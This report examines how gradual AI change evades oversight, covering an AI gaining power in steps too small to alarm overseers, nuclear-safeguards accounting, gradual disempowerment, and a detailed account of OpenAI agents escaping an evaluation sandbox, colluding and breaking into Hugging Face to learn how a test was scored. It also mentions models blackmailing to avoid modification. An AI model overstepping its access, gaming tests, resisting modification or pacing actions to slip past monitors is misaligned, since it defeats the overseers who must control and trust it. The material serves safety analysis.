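Capability thresholds also work as baselines, provided they stay fixed. An overseer who adopts every new wording of Anthropic's threshold for AI research loses track of how far the company has moved from the old wording.

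### An AI that keeps its steps small

An AI system that wanted more power than people would allow could deliberately exploit a moving baseline. Unlike the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which waits until it is strong, it would act on its goal from the beginning, in steps too small to provoke a response. It might ask for access to one more database every month and give a plausible reason each time.

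For this to succeed, the system would need to know roughly what its overseers react to, keep what it gained at each step, and stay in use long enough to finish. Staying in use might be the hardest part, unless the next model had the same goal and inherited its access.

Such a system would probably have to think about its overseers, which gives them something to look for. The forum post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022) started a debate over whether an AI could do great harm without ever thinking about deceiving anyone. A commenter called Buck thought this unlikely. People will try to notice an AI gaining power, so if they fail, the most obvious explanation is that the AI was working to keep them from noticing. They could also ask the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether its plans would disempower them, and a capable system that answered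 wrongly would probably be lying.

In reply, johnswentworth argued that overseers won't know which questions to ask about plans made by something smarter than they are. If they never ask about effects they wouldn't notice on their own, the AI has no reason to think about hiding those effects. This is a serious problem for oversight in general, but a weaker defence of the small-steps strategy. If an AI takes ten small steps when one large one would be quicker, its choice of the slower route needs an explanation. Rohin Shah made a similar point in the same discussion about an AI that rejects easy plans because they would expose it.

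Overseers might also detect a gradual approach from the size of its steps. If the limit is 5 points and an agent's requests keep coming in at 4, that pattern is suspicious even though no single request is. Overseers could make the pattern easier to spot by keeping the limit secret or changing it at random.

### How nuclear inspectors deal with small thefts

Nuclear inspectors have the most developed methods for catching somebody who deliberately takes small amounts of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't move material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount with which making a bomb becomes possible, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Removing a significant quantity all at once is called abrupt diversion, and removing it in small amounts over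 time is called protracted diversion. Inspectors have a separate goal for each.

They look for protracted diversion by keeping accounts, as a bank does. For each period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant handles only countable items, such as fuel rods, the result should be zero. A plant that handles powders and liquids nearly always shows a difference, because no measurement is exact. The agency expects an error of about 1% at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. If the plant handles 800 kilograms in a period, the expected error is about 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity.

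The IAEA's 2001 glossary says inspectors usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. At 5%, inspectors who relied on the accounts alone would miss the loss of 8 kilograms from this plant about three times in four. A country can therefore hide a theft inside the measurement error, and the agency lists this as a concealment method its inspectors must consider.

Inspectors can respond by adding up the differences over several periods. Suppose a smaller plant has an error of 2 kilograms a year, and the country removes 2 kilograms every year. After four years it has taken 8 kilograms, but the error in the four-year total is only about 4 kilograms (2 × √4) because random errors partly cancel. A test on that total would catch the theft 64% of the time, compared with 37% for four separate yearly tests with the same overall chance of a false alarm.

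Adding up the yearly measurements is clearly better, but by the time the total reveals a theft, the country has enough plutonium for a bomb. The errors also might not cancel, since a badly adjusted scale is wrong in the same direction every year. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras, which can reveal a theft of any size.

The agency bases its deadlines on how quickly a country could make a weapon. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes seven to ten days. Plutonium in used reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve. In 2001, its standard goals for detecting an abrupt diversion were one month for plutonium and similar materials that had not been in a reactor, three months for those in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Even this system could break the timing condition, because a country could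 convert plutonium metal in much less than a month. But the agency at least bases its schedule on the danger, while AI developers more often test when they release a model or after a fixed number of months.

An AI developer could copy the two separate goals by checking often for sudden jumps and less often for the total change. Keeping a consistent unit would be harder. A kilogram of plutonium is the same amount every year, but evaluators have to replace AI tests that become too easy, and scores on a new test can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Developers could link the two sets of scores by running a few old models on every new test.

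### Handing over control piece by piece

In the remaining account, people give AI systems more and more of the work of running society, and each decision to do so seems reasonable. No single model has to become dangerous in the usual sense. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), described this in *What failure looks like*. Christiano started from the idea that AI makes it easier to pursue goals people can measure, which are often not quite the goals they care about. For example, police forces want to prevent crime, but they can only measure reported crime, which also falls if they suppress complaints.

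For a while, people notice such failures and correct the measurements. As the systems become more complicated, people can no longer follow them and leave the corrections to AI as well. Christiano suggested that there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would feel uneasy, but they would also be getting richer, and experts would honestly disagree about whether the situation was good or bad.

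A fixed baseline does not solve this problem. An official who compared this year's reported crime with the figure from 20 years earlier would see a great apparent improvement, because reported crime had drifted away from actual crime.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In the second type, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. The paper's example, set in 2040, combines manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment.

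Most people would notice much of that, since AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs in the scenario. They might not notice how much less disruption society could now withstand. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 units, and each disruption lowers this limit by 5. At first it could survive a shock of 50, but after ten disruptions the same shock would cause a collapse. Someone who tracked only the size of the shocks would see nothing unusual about the one that caused the collapse.

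Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why people might lose influence even if every AI system did what its users asked. People steer society by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI takes over this work, governments and companies have less reason to look after people, and votes and purchases may also have less effect.

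Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage at which people are still well off but make fewer and fewer of the decisions, and rapid economic growth hides the change. They admit that the change would be hard to measure, partly because many of the systems involved have no outside reference point. The economy is easier to measure because pay for human labour has stayed at around 60% of US national income for over a century, which makes it a good fixed baseline. If that share fell by one point a year, no single year would look remarkable, but a statistician would see the trend within a decade. No comparable figure exists for how far a government still depends on its citizens, or for how much of a culture people still create themselves.

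Even noticing might not be enough. A company that kept people in charge could lose business to one that didn't, and countries face the same pressure from one another. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on it at the same time as it stops relying on their taxes.

Late steps may also be impossible to undo. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers, where almost everybody doing anything, counting the AIs, would oppose going back. *Rogue AIs*, part of an overview of catastrophic risks, describes a related problem, in which groups of AIs behave well for years or decades and go wrong only after people have given them considerable power, so every handover would follow a good safety record.

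This account is right only if each handover brings a visible benefit, the loss of control is hard to measure, and competition punishes those who hold back. People also have to put up with it, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that they would. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. A bank can fail just because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists.

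The objection is strong against any forecast of a smooth, quiet decline, but weaker against the claim that people could lose control, because opposition has to be aimed at the right thing and come early enough. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought that they would mostly be poorly directed and that countries which slowed down would fall behind. Jedlička claims only that conflict would make the future much less predictable, not that it would make the outcome safe.

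### How quickly people forget what was normal

Weather research shows that ordinary people use a moving baseline without realising it. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and Lehner, 2019) used Twitter posts to find which temperatures people thought worth mentioning. The university's account (Kerlin, 2019) reports that people base their idea of normal weather on roughly the past two to eight years. When the researchers applied this baseline to climate projections, temperatures rose a great deal during this century, but the difference from what people would consider normal stayed small and hard to distinguish from zero.

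If the climate warmed by 0.03 degrees every year, and people compared each year with the average of the previous eight, every year would seem about 0.14 degrees warmer than normal. That would still be true after a century, when the total warming had reached 3 degrees.

The study measured what people remarked on, not what they believed. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study doesn't show whether fading surprise affects people's views on climate change, which depend on many other things, including politics. Someone may find this summer ordinary and still know from a graph that the world is warming. Safety teams have similar graphs for AI, so the result is a better guide to how the public might react to AI than to how a careful evaluator would.

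The way data is presented also affects how much change people see. In 2025, Grace Liu and colleagues showed some people a town's winter temperatures over many years and showed others whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same warming, but people who saw the yes-or-no version thought the climate had changed more. A safety team could similarly report whether a model can break into a particular network, instead of saying that its score has gone up by 4 points.

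A single yes-or-no result can come too late, however. AISI's Zero Energy network produced a clear result only once the models could already complete the whole attack. A series of such milestones would be better, with the first ones well below the dangerous level.

Real frogs leave slowly heated water when it gets too hot for them, although writers on this subject often mention a frog that stays until the water boils. A real frog reacts to the temperature itself rather than to recent changes in it, so it has the fixed baseline that the overseer in the argument lacks.

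### When slow progress helps the overseer

There is a good case for expecting gradual progress to help. A model that improves by 40 points in one jump will set off any alarm, but by then it can already do the dangerous thing. If the same improvement takes ten monthly releases, the overseer has ten chances to look. Even if each release has only a 20% chance of prompting somebody to review the whole record, there is an 89% chance that somebody will do so by the tenth (1 − 0.8^10). Failed attempts add to the evidence, which is why Garfinkel expected gradual progress to give people warning.

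Whether small steps really escape attention depends on how fast the chance of detection falls as the steps get smaller. Here are two possibilities for a total rise of 40 points:

| How the chance of detection depends on step size | One 40-point step | Ten 4-point steps | Forty 1-point steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the size (1% per point) | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| In proportion to the square of the size | 40% | 4% | 1% |

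An AI that split up its steps would gain very little in the first row but would almost certainly escape detection in the second. An alarm that ignores everything below a certain size is more extreme than the second row, because the chance of detecting steps below that size is zero. Security logs can be closer to the first row, because they record every file an intruder opens, even if there are only a few. Overseers can therefore make small steps less attractive by recording events of every size, even if they investigate only some of them.

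In the discussion below the post, Christiano wrote that most ways for an AI to corrupt the sensors people rely on would pass through intermediate stages, with hints that a weaker AI could recognise. People could then train the system not to corrupt the sensors. Christiano expected this approach to fail eventually, but quite late, and thought it more likely than not that people would avoid catastrophe.

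Training away small failures can also hide the larger risk, though. *What failure looks like* warns that if people deal with small failures well, they may never see medium-sized ones, and may do nothing about the larger risk until a clear warning arrives. An overseer who corrects each fault and then forgets it has moved the baseline again. Keeping a count of the corrections would avoid this, and the overseer could apply a cumulative sum to that count just as well as to test scores.

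The extra time may also be shorter than the word "gradual" suggests. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that the period when people could still change course might look brief from outside, perhaps about a year. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that the in-between stages were unstable. He expected that people with AI systems fairly well aligned with their wishes would immediately use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose whatever power they had left. If Shulman is right, a slow drift over decades is unlikely, and people would probably not have long to notice the problem.

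Whether people can undo a change matters as much as how fast it happens. A company that discovers after six releases that its models have become too good at hacking can withdraw all six, provided it hasn't let anyone download them, so a late alarm may still be good enough. A government that discovers after 20 years that it can't run its tax system without AI can't undo that dependence, so it would have needed an alarm while the change still looked harmless. More observations also help only if somebody connects them, as the signals OpenAI missed between May and July 2026 show.

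## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: what OpenAI saw and when

Between May and July 2026, people at OpenAI saw several signs that the company's agents were getting around their restrictions, but nobody connected those signs until after the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 then joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

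### Three signs before the attack

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is the most complete record of who noticed what. It dates the first precursors to the spring. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a task that required internet access, and it tried and failed to get online. On May 12, another agent left a message asking if others had a file it needed.

By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and going online without permission, the two behaviours that later made the July attack possible. OpenAI doesn't say what the team made of them or whom it told. Only that team knew at the time, and the leaders in charge of responding to incidents still didn't understand the problem in July, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes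 the company as having known in late May.

The second sign came on June 27, when a security tool detected a scan of the company's research network. On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an improvised message board. They advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't say why, but a plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere can look like a model doing its task. By then, agents had already given themselves administrator access to a shared server, which was part of OpenAI's real infrastructure and not a target in the test.

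Late on July 4, that server crashed under the agents' traffic. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account, along with other evidence that agents had taken control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had exploited. They reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6, and the hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

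The responders treated the crash as a security flaw in one piece of software and quickly dealt with that flaw. They didn't address the cause, which was that the agents had tasks they couldn't solve and tended to look for help outside the test. The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. Patel (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that OpenAI didn't realise in early July that agents had been using the server to communicate. On-call staff had discovered this eight days before the July 5 investigation, but the information hadn't reached the leaders responsible for the response.

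This also makes it doubtful that stopping the evaluation on June 27 would have been enough. Staff might have fixed one flaw and restarted it a few days later, as they did in July.

When OpenAI went back over a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Nobody had plotted these trends beforehand, and anyone who compared each odd event only with the last one would have seen a series of small changes.

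OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' extra effort did not improve their results. A safety team that judged hacking ability by the ExploitGym score would therefore have missed the strongest evidence of it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that models are now so capable "in so many dimensions" that people can lose track of any one dimension, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

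### The victim goes first

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday, July 11, and remained active there until Monday, July 13. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the attack with a system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. But Hugging Face was also slow. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the company's tools picked up signals, but its systems didn't raise the alerts to the right priority while the attack was under way.

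Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' access on July 13, before OpenAI knew about the attack. Many of the agents had stopped running the day before, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. It didn't know which model had powered them, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. CTech reports that, according to Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people, the two companies didn't discuss OpenAI's role until around July 20.

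OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement as news of an attack by someone else. In hindsight, the description of a swarm of agents that appeared to run on security research software was a strong clue, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a security test the week before.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, but they still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The agents had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The alert nevertheless led investigators to discover that earlier attack.

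OpenAI's responders connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, singles out this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. The company publicly acknowledged its responsibility on July 21.

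| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, May 12 | An internal team sees such activity, about May 26 | 14 |
| The team's sighting, about May 26 | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | 46 |
| Security alert, June 27 | Break-in, July 11 | 14 |
| Server taken offline, July 5 | Break-in, July 11 | 6 |
| Break-in, July 11 | OpenAI's internal alert, July 19 | 8 |
| Hugging Face's announcement, July 16 | OpenAI identifies its agents, July 20 | 4 |
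| Identification, July 20 | OpenAI's public statement, July 21 | 1 |

OpenAI therefore had plenty of time. The first message came 60 days before the break-in, and somebody noticed the activity within about two weeks. That left 46 days to decide and act, and halting an evaluation takes only hours. In terms of the six links, the signs existed, but the people who saw them either didn't recognise what they meant or didn't get the information to someone who would act on it.

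OpenAI largely accepts this. In its technical report, it concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post of the same day it uses the stronger "should have". The signals do look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, and if there were hundreds, almost all of them harmless, the one on June 27 would have been easy to underrate. That excuse is weaker for July 5. Responders knew that day that agents had taken over a server, and the company restarted the evaluations two days later.

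### Did oversight work?

Oversight arguably worked. Two companies detected the agents' activity independently, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within three days. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report, the datasets the agents opened were five sets of solutions to hacking tests, although OpenAI adds that they also copied four private collections of code. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The July 19 alert didn't depend on Hugging Face's announcement, so OpenAI would probably have discovered its part without it.

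But the damage stayed small mainly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored. The agents were also fairly careful. Forlini reports that, according to Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, whenever they sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. With the same access and a goal that required destroying something, they could have done great harm before anyone at OpenAI knew they had left the test.

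Most safety plans rely on developers noticing a danger before it arrives. OpenAI noticed eight days after the break-in began and understood what had happened a day later, and Hugging Face went public first. People did learn of the danger before a catastrophe, which is valuable, but OpenAI's oversight did little to prevent one.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. That was too much to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

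Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it barely covers who noticed what. OpenAI limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the records they read date from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the May incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so they couldn't check its claims. The dates when staff saw each signal therefore come from OpenAI's account, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

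OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the broad scope and terms of their work. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also acknowledge that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions, but they are unusually frank about how much voluntary access can shape an investigation.

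The investigation left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which Patel considers even more concerning than the one on Hugging Face. That attack set off the July 19 alert, which finally led OpenAI to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in.

### New rules for stopping an experiment

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations behind the attack. The company now requires them for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity.

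The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under the new rule, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. Weekend cover matters because all three of OpenAI's security alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Hugging Face made a similar change after its own weekend attack.

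The speed of the response also matters. In the hours between the July 19 alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. The company is building tools that would let staff halt every evaluation of a given type at once. It needs them because a shutdown can be incomplete. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using the main model's family was shut down, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

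OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond when its models misbehave, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. This addresses the failure of early July more directly than better alarms would, provided that the person who approves the restart is told about any misbehaviour already seen.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough, but the estimate is probably generous. OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to make the system better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the incident is no longer a fair test, and the next one may look different. The monitors also depend on models' intentions being visible in their reasoning, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much its reasoning could reveal.

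The 30-minute rule also depends on the responder's judgement. A responder who believed on June 27 that network scanning was a normal part of a hacking test could have declared the alert false well within the limit.

### Older incidents that came to light later

The Hugging Face attack prompted companies to search their records, and they found more cases. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI kept adding to its own list of cases into the autumn.

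Outsiders were the first to report some of these cases. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts began in mid-May, about 16 weeks earlier. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. It had known about the incident for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the case because the case resembled ones it had already shared.

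That reasoning overlooks the value of knowing how many incidents there were. One agent misusing an outside website might be an accident, but the same behaviour on many sites is a pattern, which outsiders can't see if the company reports only the first example. Five days after the wiki report, researchers said they had found the agents on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). OpenAI promised rules for when it would report such incidents. In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

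The best-documented delay is the 84 days before Australia was notified that an OpenAI model had accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The model was researching healthcare costs when it got into parts of the portal on June 18, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in September. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had found evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records.

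Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about 58 days after it happened, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then took about 26 days to tell the Australian government, and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but during the second OpenAI already knew about the incident and was completing its investigation.

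OpenAI sent its warning in a five-paragraph email on September 10, to a public inbox that staff at Services Australia, a government agency, checked once a day. They read it on September 11 and told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency on September 15. They first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, 96 days after the model got in.

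## From warning to action: the smoke-filled room and AI warning shots

Two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff at OpenAI saw agents doing something they shouldn't and advised that the test could continue. Psychologists were studying this kind of inaction long before many people worried about AI, and one of their experiments is now central to a long argument about whether people would respond to a warning that AI had become dangerous.

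### Students in a room filling with smoke

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) tested whether students would report smoke entering a room where they were filling in a questionnaire. They fed white smoke through a vent in the wall, watched through a one-way mirror, and waited six minutes for someone to report it as the smoke thickened.

| Who was in the room | Number of trials | How often somebody reported the smoke |
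|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students, no actors | 8 | 38% |

If the student asked about the smoke, the actors said only that they didn't know. The nine students who stayed put beside the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes, opened the window and went on with their questionnaires, according to the researchers' description quoted in *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008).

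The groups of three matter more for AI because all three students were real subjects. If they had behaved as students did alone, somebody should have raised the alarm in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), according to the researchers' calculation, which Gizmodo reports. Somebody did so in only three of the eight groups, about what we would expect if each student's chance of reporting had fallen from 75% to about 15%. With only eight groups, the true share in which somebody would report could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is far below 98%.

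The students who kept quiet told the researchers afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two had thought it was a gas to make them answer truthfully (quoted in Katja Grace, 2021). They didn't say that they had been too embarrassed to speak, and nearly all claimed to have taken little notice of the other people in the room. Latané and Darley thought that calm companions had made the smoke seem harmless. If so, the students failed to recognise the danger, the fourth of the six links, and never got as far as deciding whether to act. OpenAI's on-call staff also had a harmless explanation available, since they were running a hacking test.

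### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiment to argue that people waiting for a clear sign of dangerous AI will wait too long. He began by asking why people leave a building for a fire alarm but sit through smoke. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, because most alarms are false.

His explanation was that people are afraid of looking foolish and mistake this fear for doubt about whether there is a fire. An alarm removes the fear because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it too, which philosophers call common knowledge. Anyone can then walk out without losing face.

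Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can. One of his reasons was that even inventors often can't tell how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939, three years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain one. Outsiders know even less, so they will be more surprised.

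People can also explain away any success. A computer's win over the world chess champion in 1997 showed partly that computers had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. A sceptic can say that the next milestone also needed less than people had thought. Yudkowsky added that many experts would accept that AGI was close only when they could see how to build it with existing tools, and that by then it would be too late to prepare.

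He also doubted that confident forecasts had much thought behind them. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said that programs wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the best programs then scored between 50% and 60%. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

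The forecasting record since 2024 supports Yudkowsky on the experts. But his argument is about AGI, which people define in different ways, and it applies less well to a single dangerous ability. When AISI reported that two models could break into its hardest test network, people could understand the result without a theory of intelligence, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to check their defences immediately. An alarm for one kind of danger is therefore easier to imagine than one for AI as a whole.

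### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that people are less cautious in company, at least on average, but doubts that alarms correct this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in their seats even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited until a fire warden told them what to do, then left quickly. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, where all ten people who died had been in the restaurant. Some customers there reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

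This is a problem for the common-knowledge theory. If people sometimes ignore alarms, somebody who hears one can't be sure the others will think it sensible to leave. Grace thinks alarms help for more ordinary reasons. They wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and give a cautious person something to point to besides a feeling. In a school or an office, staying inside may also mean arguing with whoever is in charge.

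She questions the usual reading of the 1968 results too. Embarrassment can't fully explain them, because Latané and Darley had found something similar when participants couldn't be seen. People who heard a stranger having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too. Students also noticed the smoke more slowly in company. A student alone typically spotted it within five seconds, while the first person in a group to spot it typically took 20.

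Grace even asks whether the groups were wrong. Each student could see that two other people looked calm, which was some evidence that there was no danger, and there was in fact no fire. This seems the weakest of her points, because smoke thick enough to make people cough is worth reporting whatever its cause.

Her main argument is that people have often dealt with risks without any single alarm. A few scientists worried about experiments that moved genes between organisms. Other scientists disagreed, but the worry spread until researchers met at the Asilomar conference to discuss it. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But the report was produced because smaller groups were already concerned. During the Covid pandemic, caution rose and fell, and people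 never really agreed on how much was right. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, which must be one of the clearest signals in history, didn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Japan still had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

In Grace's account, concern builds through conversation. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, somebody else says yes, and a third person gets up to look. Whether this works can depend on small differences between people. Suppose ten researchers all privately think that a project is unsafe. One will object whatever the others do, the second will object once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up objecting. If the second researcher instead needed to hear two objections first, the first would object alone and the other nine would keep quiet, although the group would be hardly less worried.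 Yudkowsky expects groups to get stuck like this. Grace expects that somebody will usually get the others to act, and recommends making this easier, for instance by having people discuss their worries in pairs before they speak in front of a room.

Both outcomes happen, so her examples don't settle what to expect with AI. They also involved dangers that left people a good deal of time to act. The worldwide treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer came in 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report. Grace herself suspected that a coordinated response to AI would come too late.

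Her most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance, when caution isn't embarrassing, how much smoke will set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks early and getting respected authorities to agree on the precautions that should follow. Capability thresholds are an attempt at this, but developers have put more work into setting them than into deciding what to do once they are met. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after it announced that it had met its threshold for AI research.

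### What a warning shot can do

If no alarm exists, an accident might alert people instead. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of a catastrophe, that shows people a danger is real. Joseph Carlsmith discusses warning shots in the 2022 version of his report on power-seeking AI. Warning shots are more likely if progress is gradual, as Garfinkel argued. A real failure is more persuasive than a theory, and it can attract money and researchers to the problem.

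But noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that it will be solved. A developer may find a remedy that works on the system that failed but not on a stronger one. Even if everybody agrees that the danger is real, some developers may carry on because the rewards are so large. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of heeding a warning, the chance that all five do is 59%. Slow progress can make this worse by giving more companies time to reach the same level. With ten developers, the chance that all of them heed the warning is 35%. Slow progress therefore helps only if people use the time to find a lasting remedy and get everyone to adopt it.

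Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, are more pessimistic. By August 2025, AI models had cheated on programming tasks and lied to the people testing them. In laboratory tests, some had tried to blackmail people to avoid being modified, or to escape from the computers they ran on. Around 2010, people said that the world would surely take notice if an AI did such things. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the world responded with "a collective shrug".

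They think this happened because each case had something reassuring about it. The model misbehaved only some of the time, or only in a contrived test, or perhaps it was playing a role. The next case was slightly worse but no longer news, because the baseline for what shocks people had moved too.

They think a bigger accident might not help either. An AI capable of killing everyone won't make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that humanity survives will probably come from a much weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

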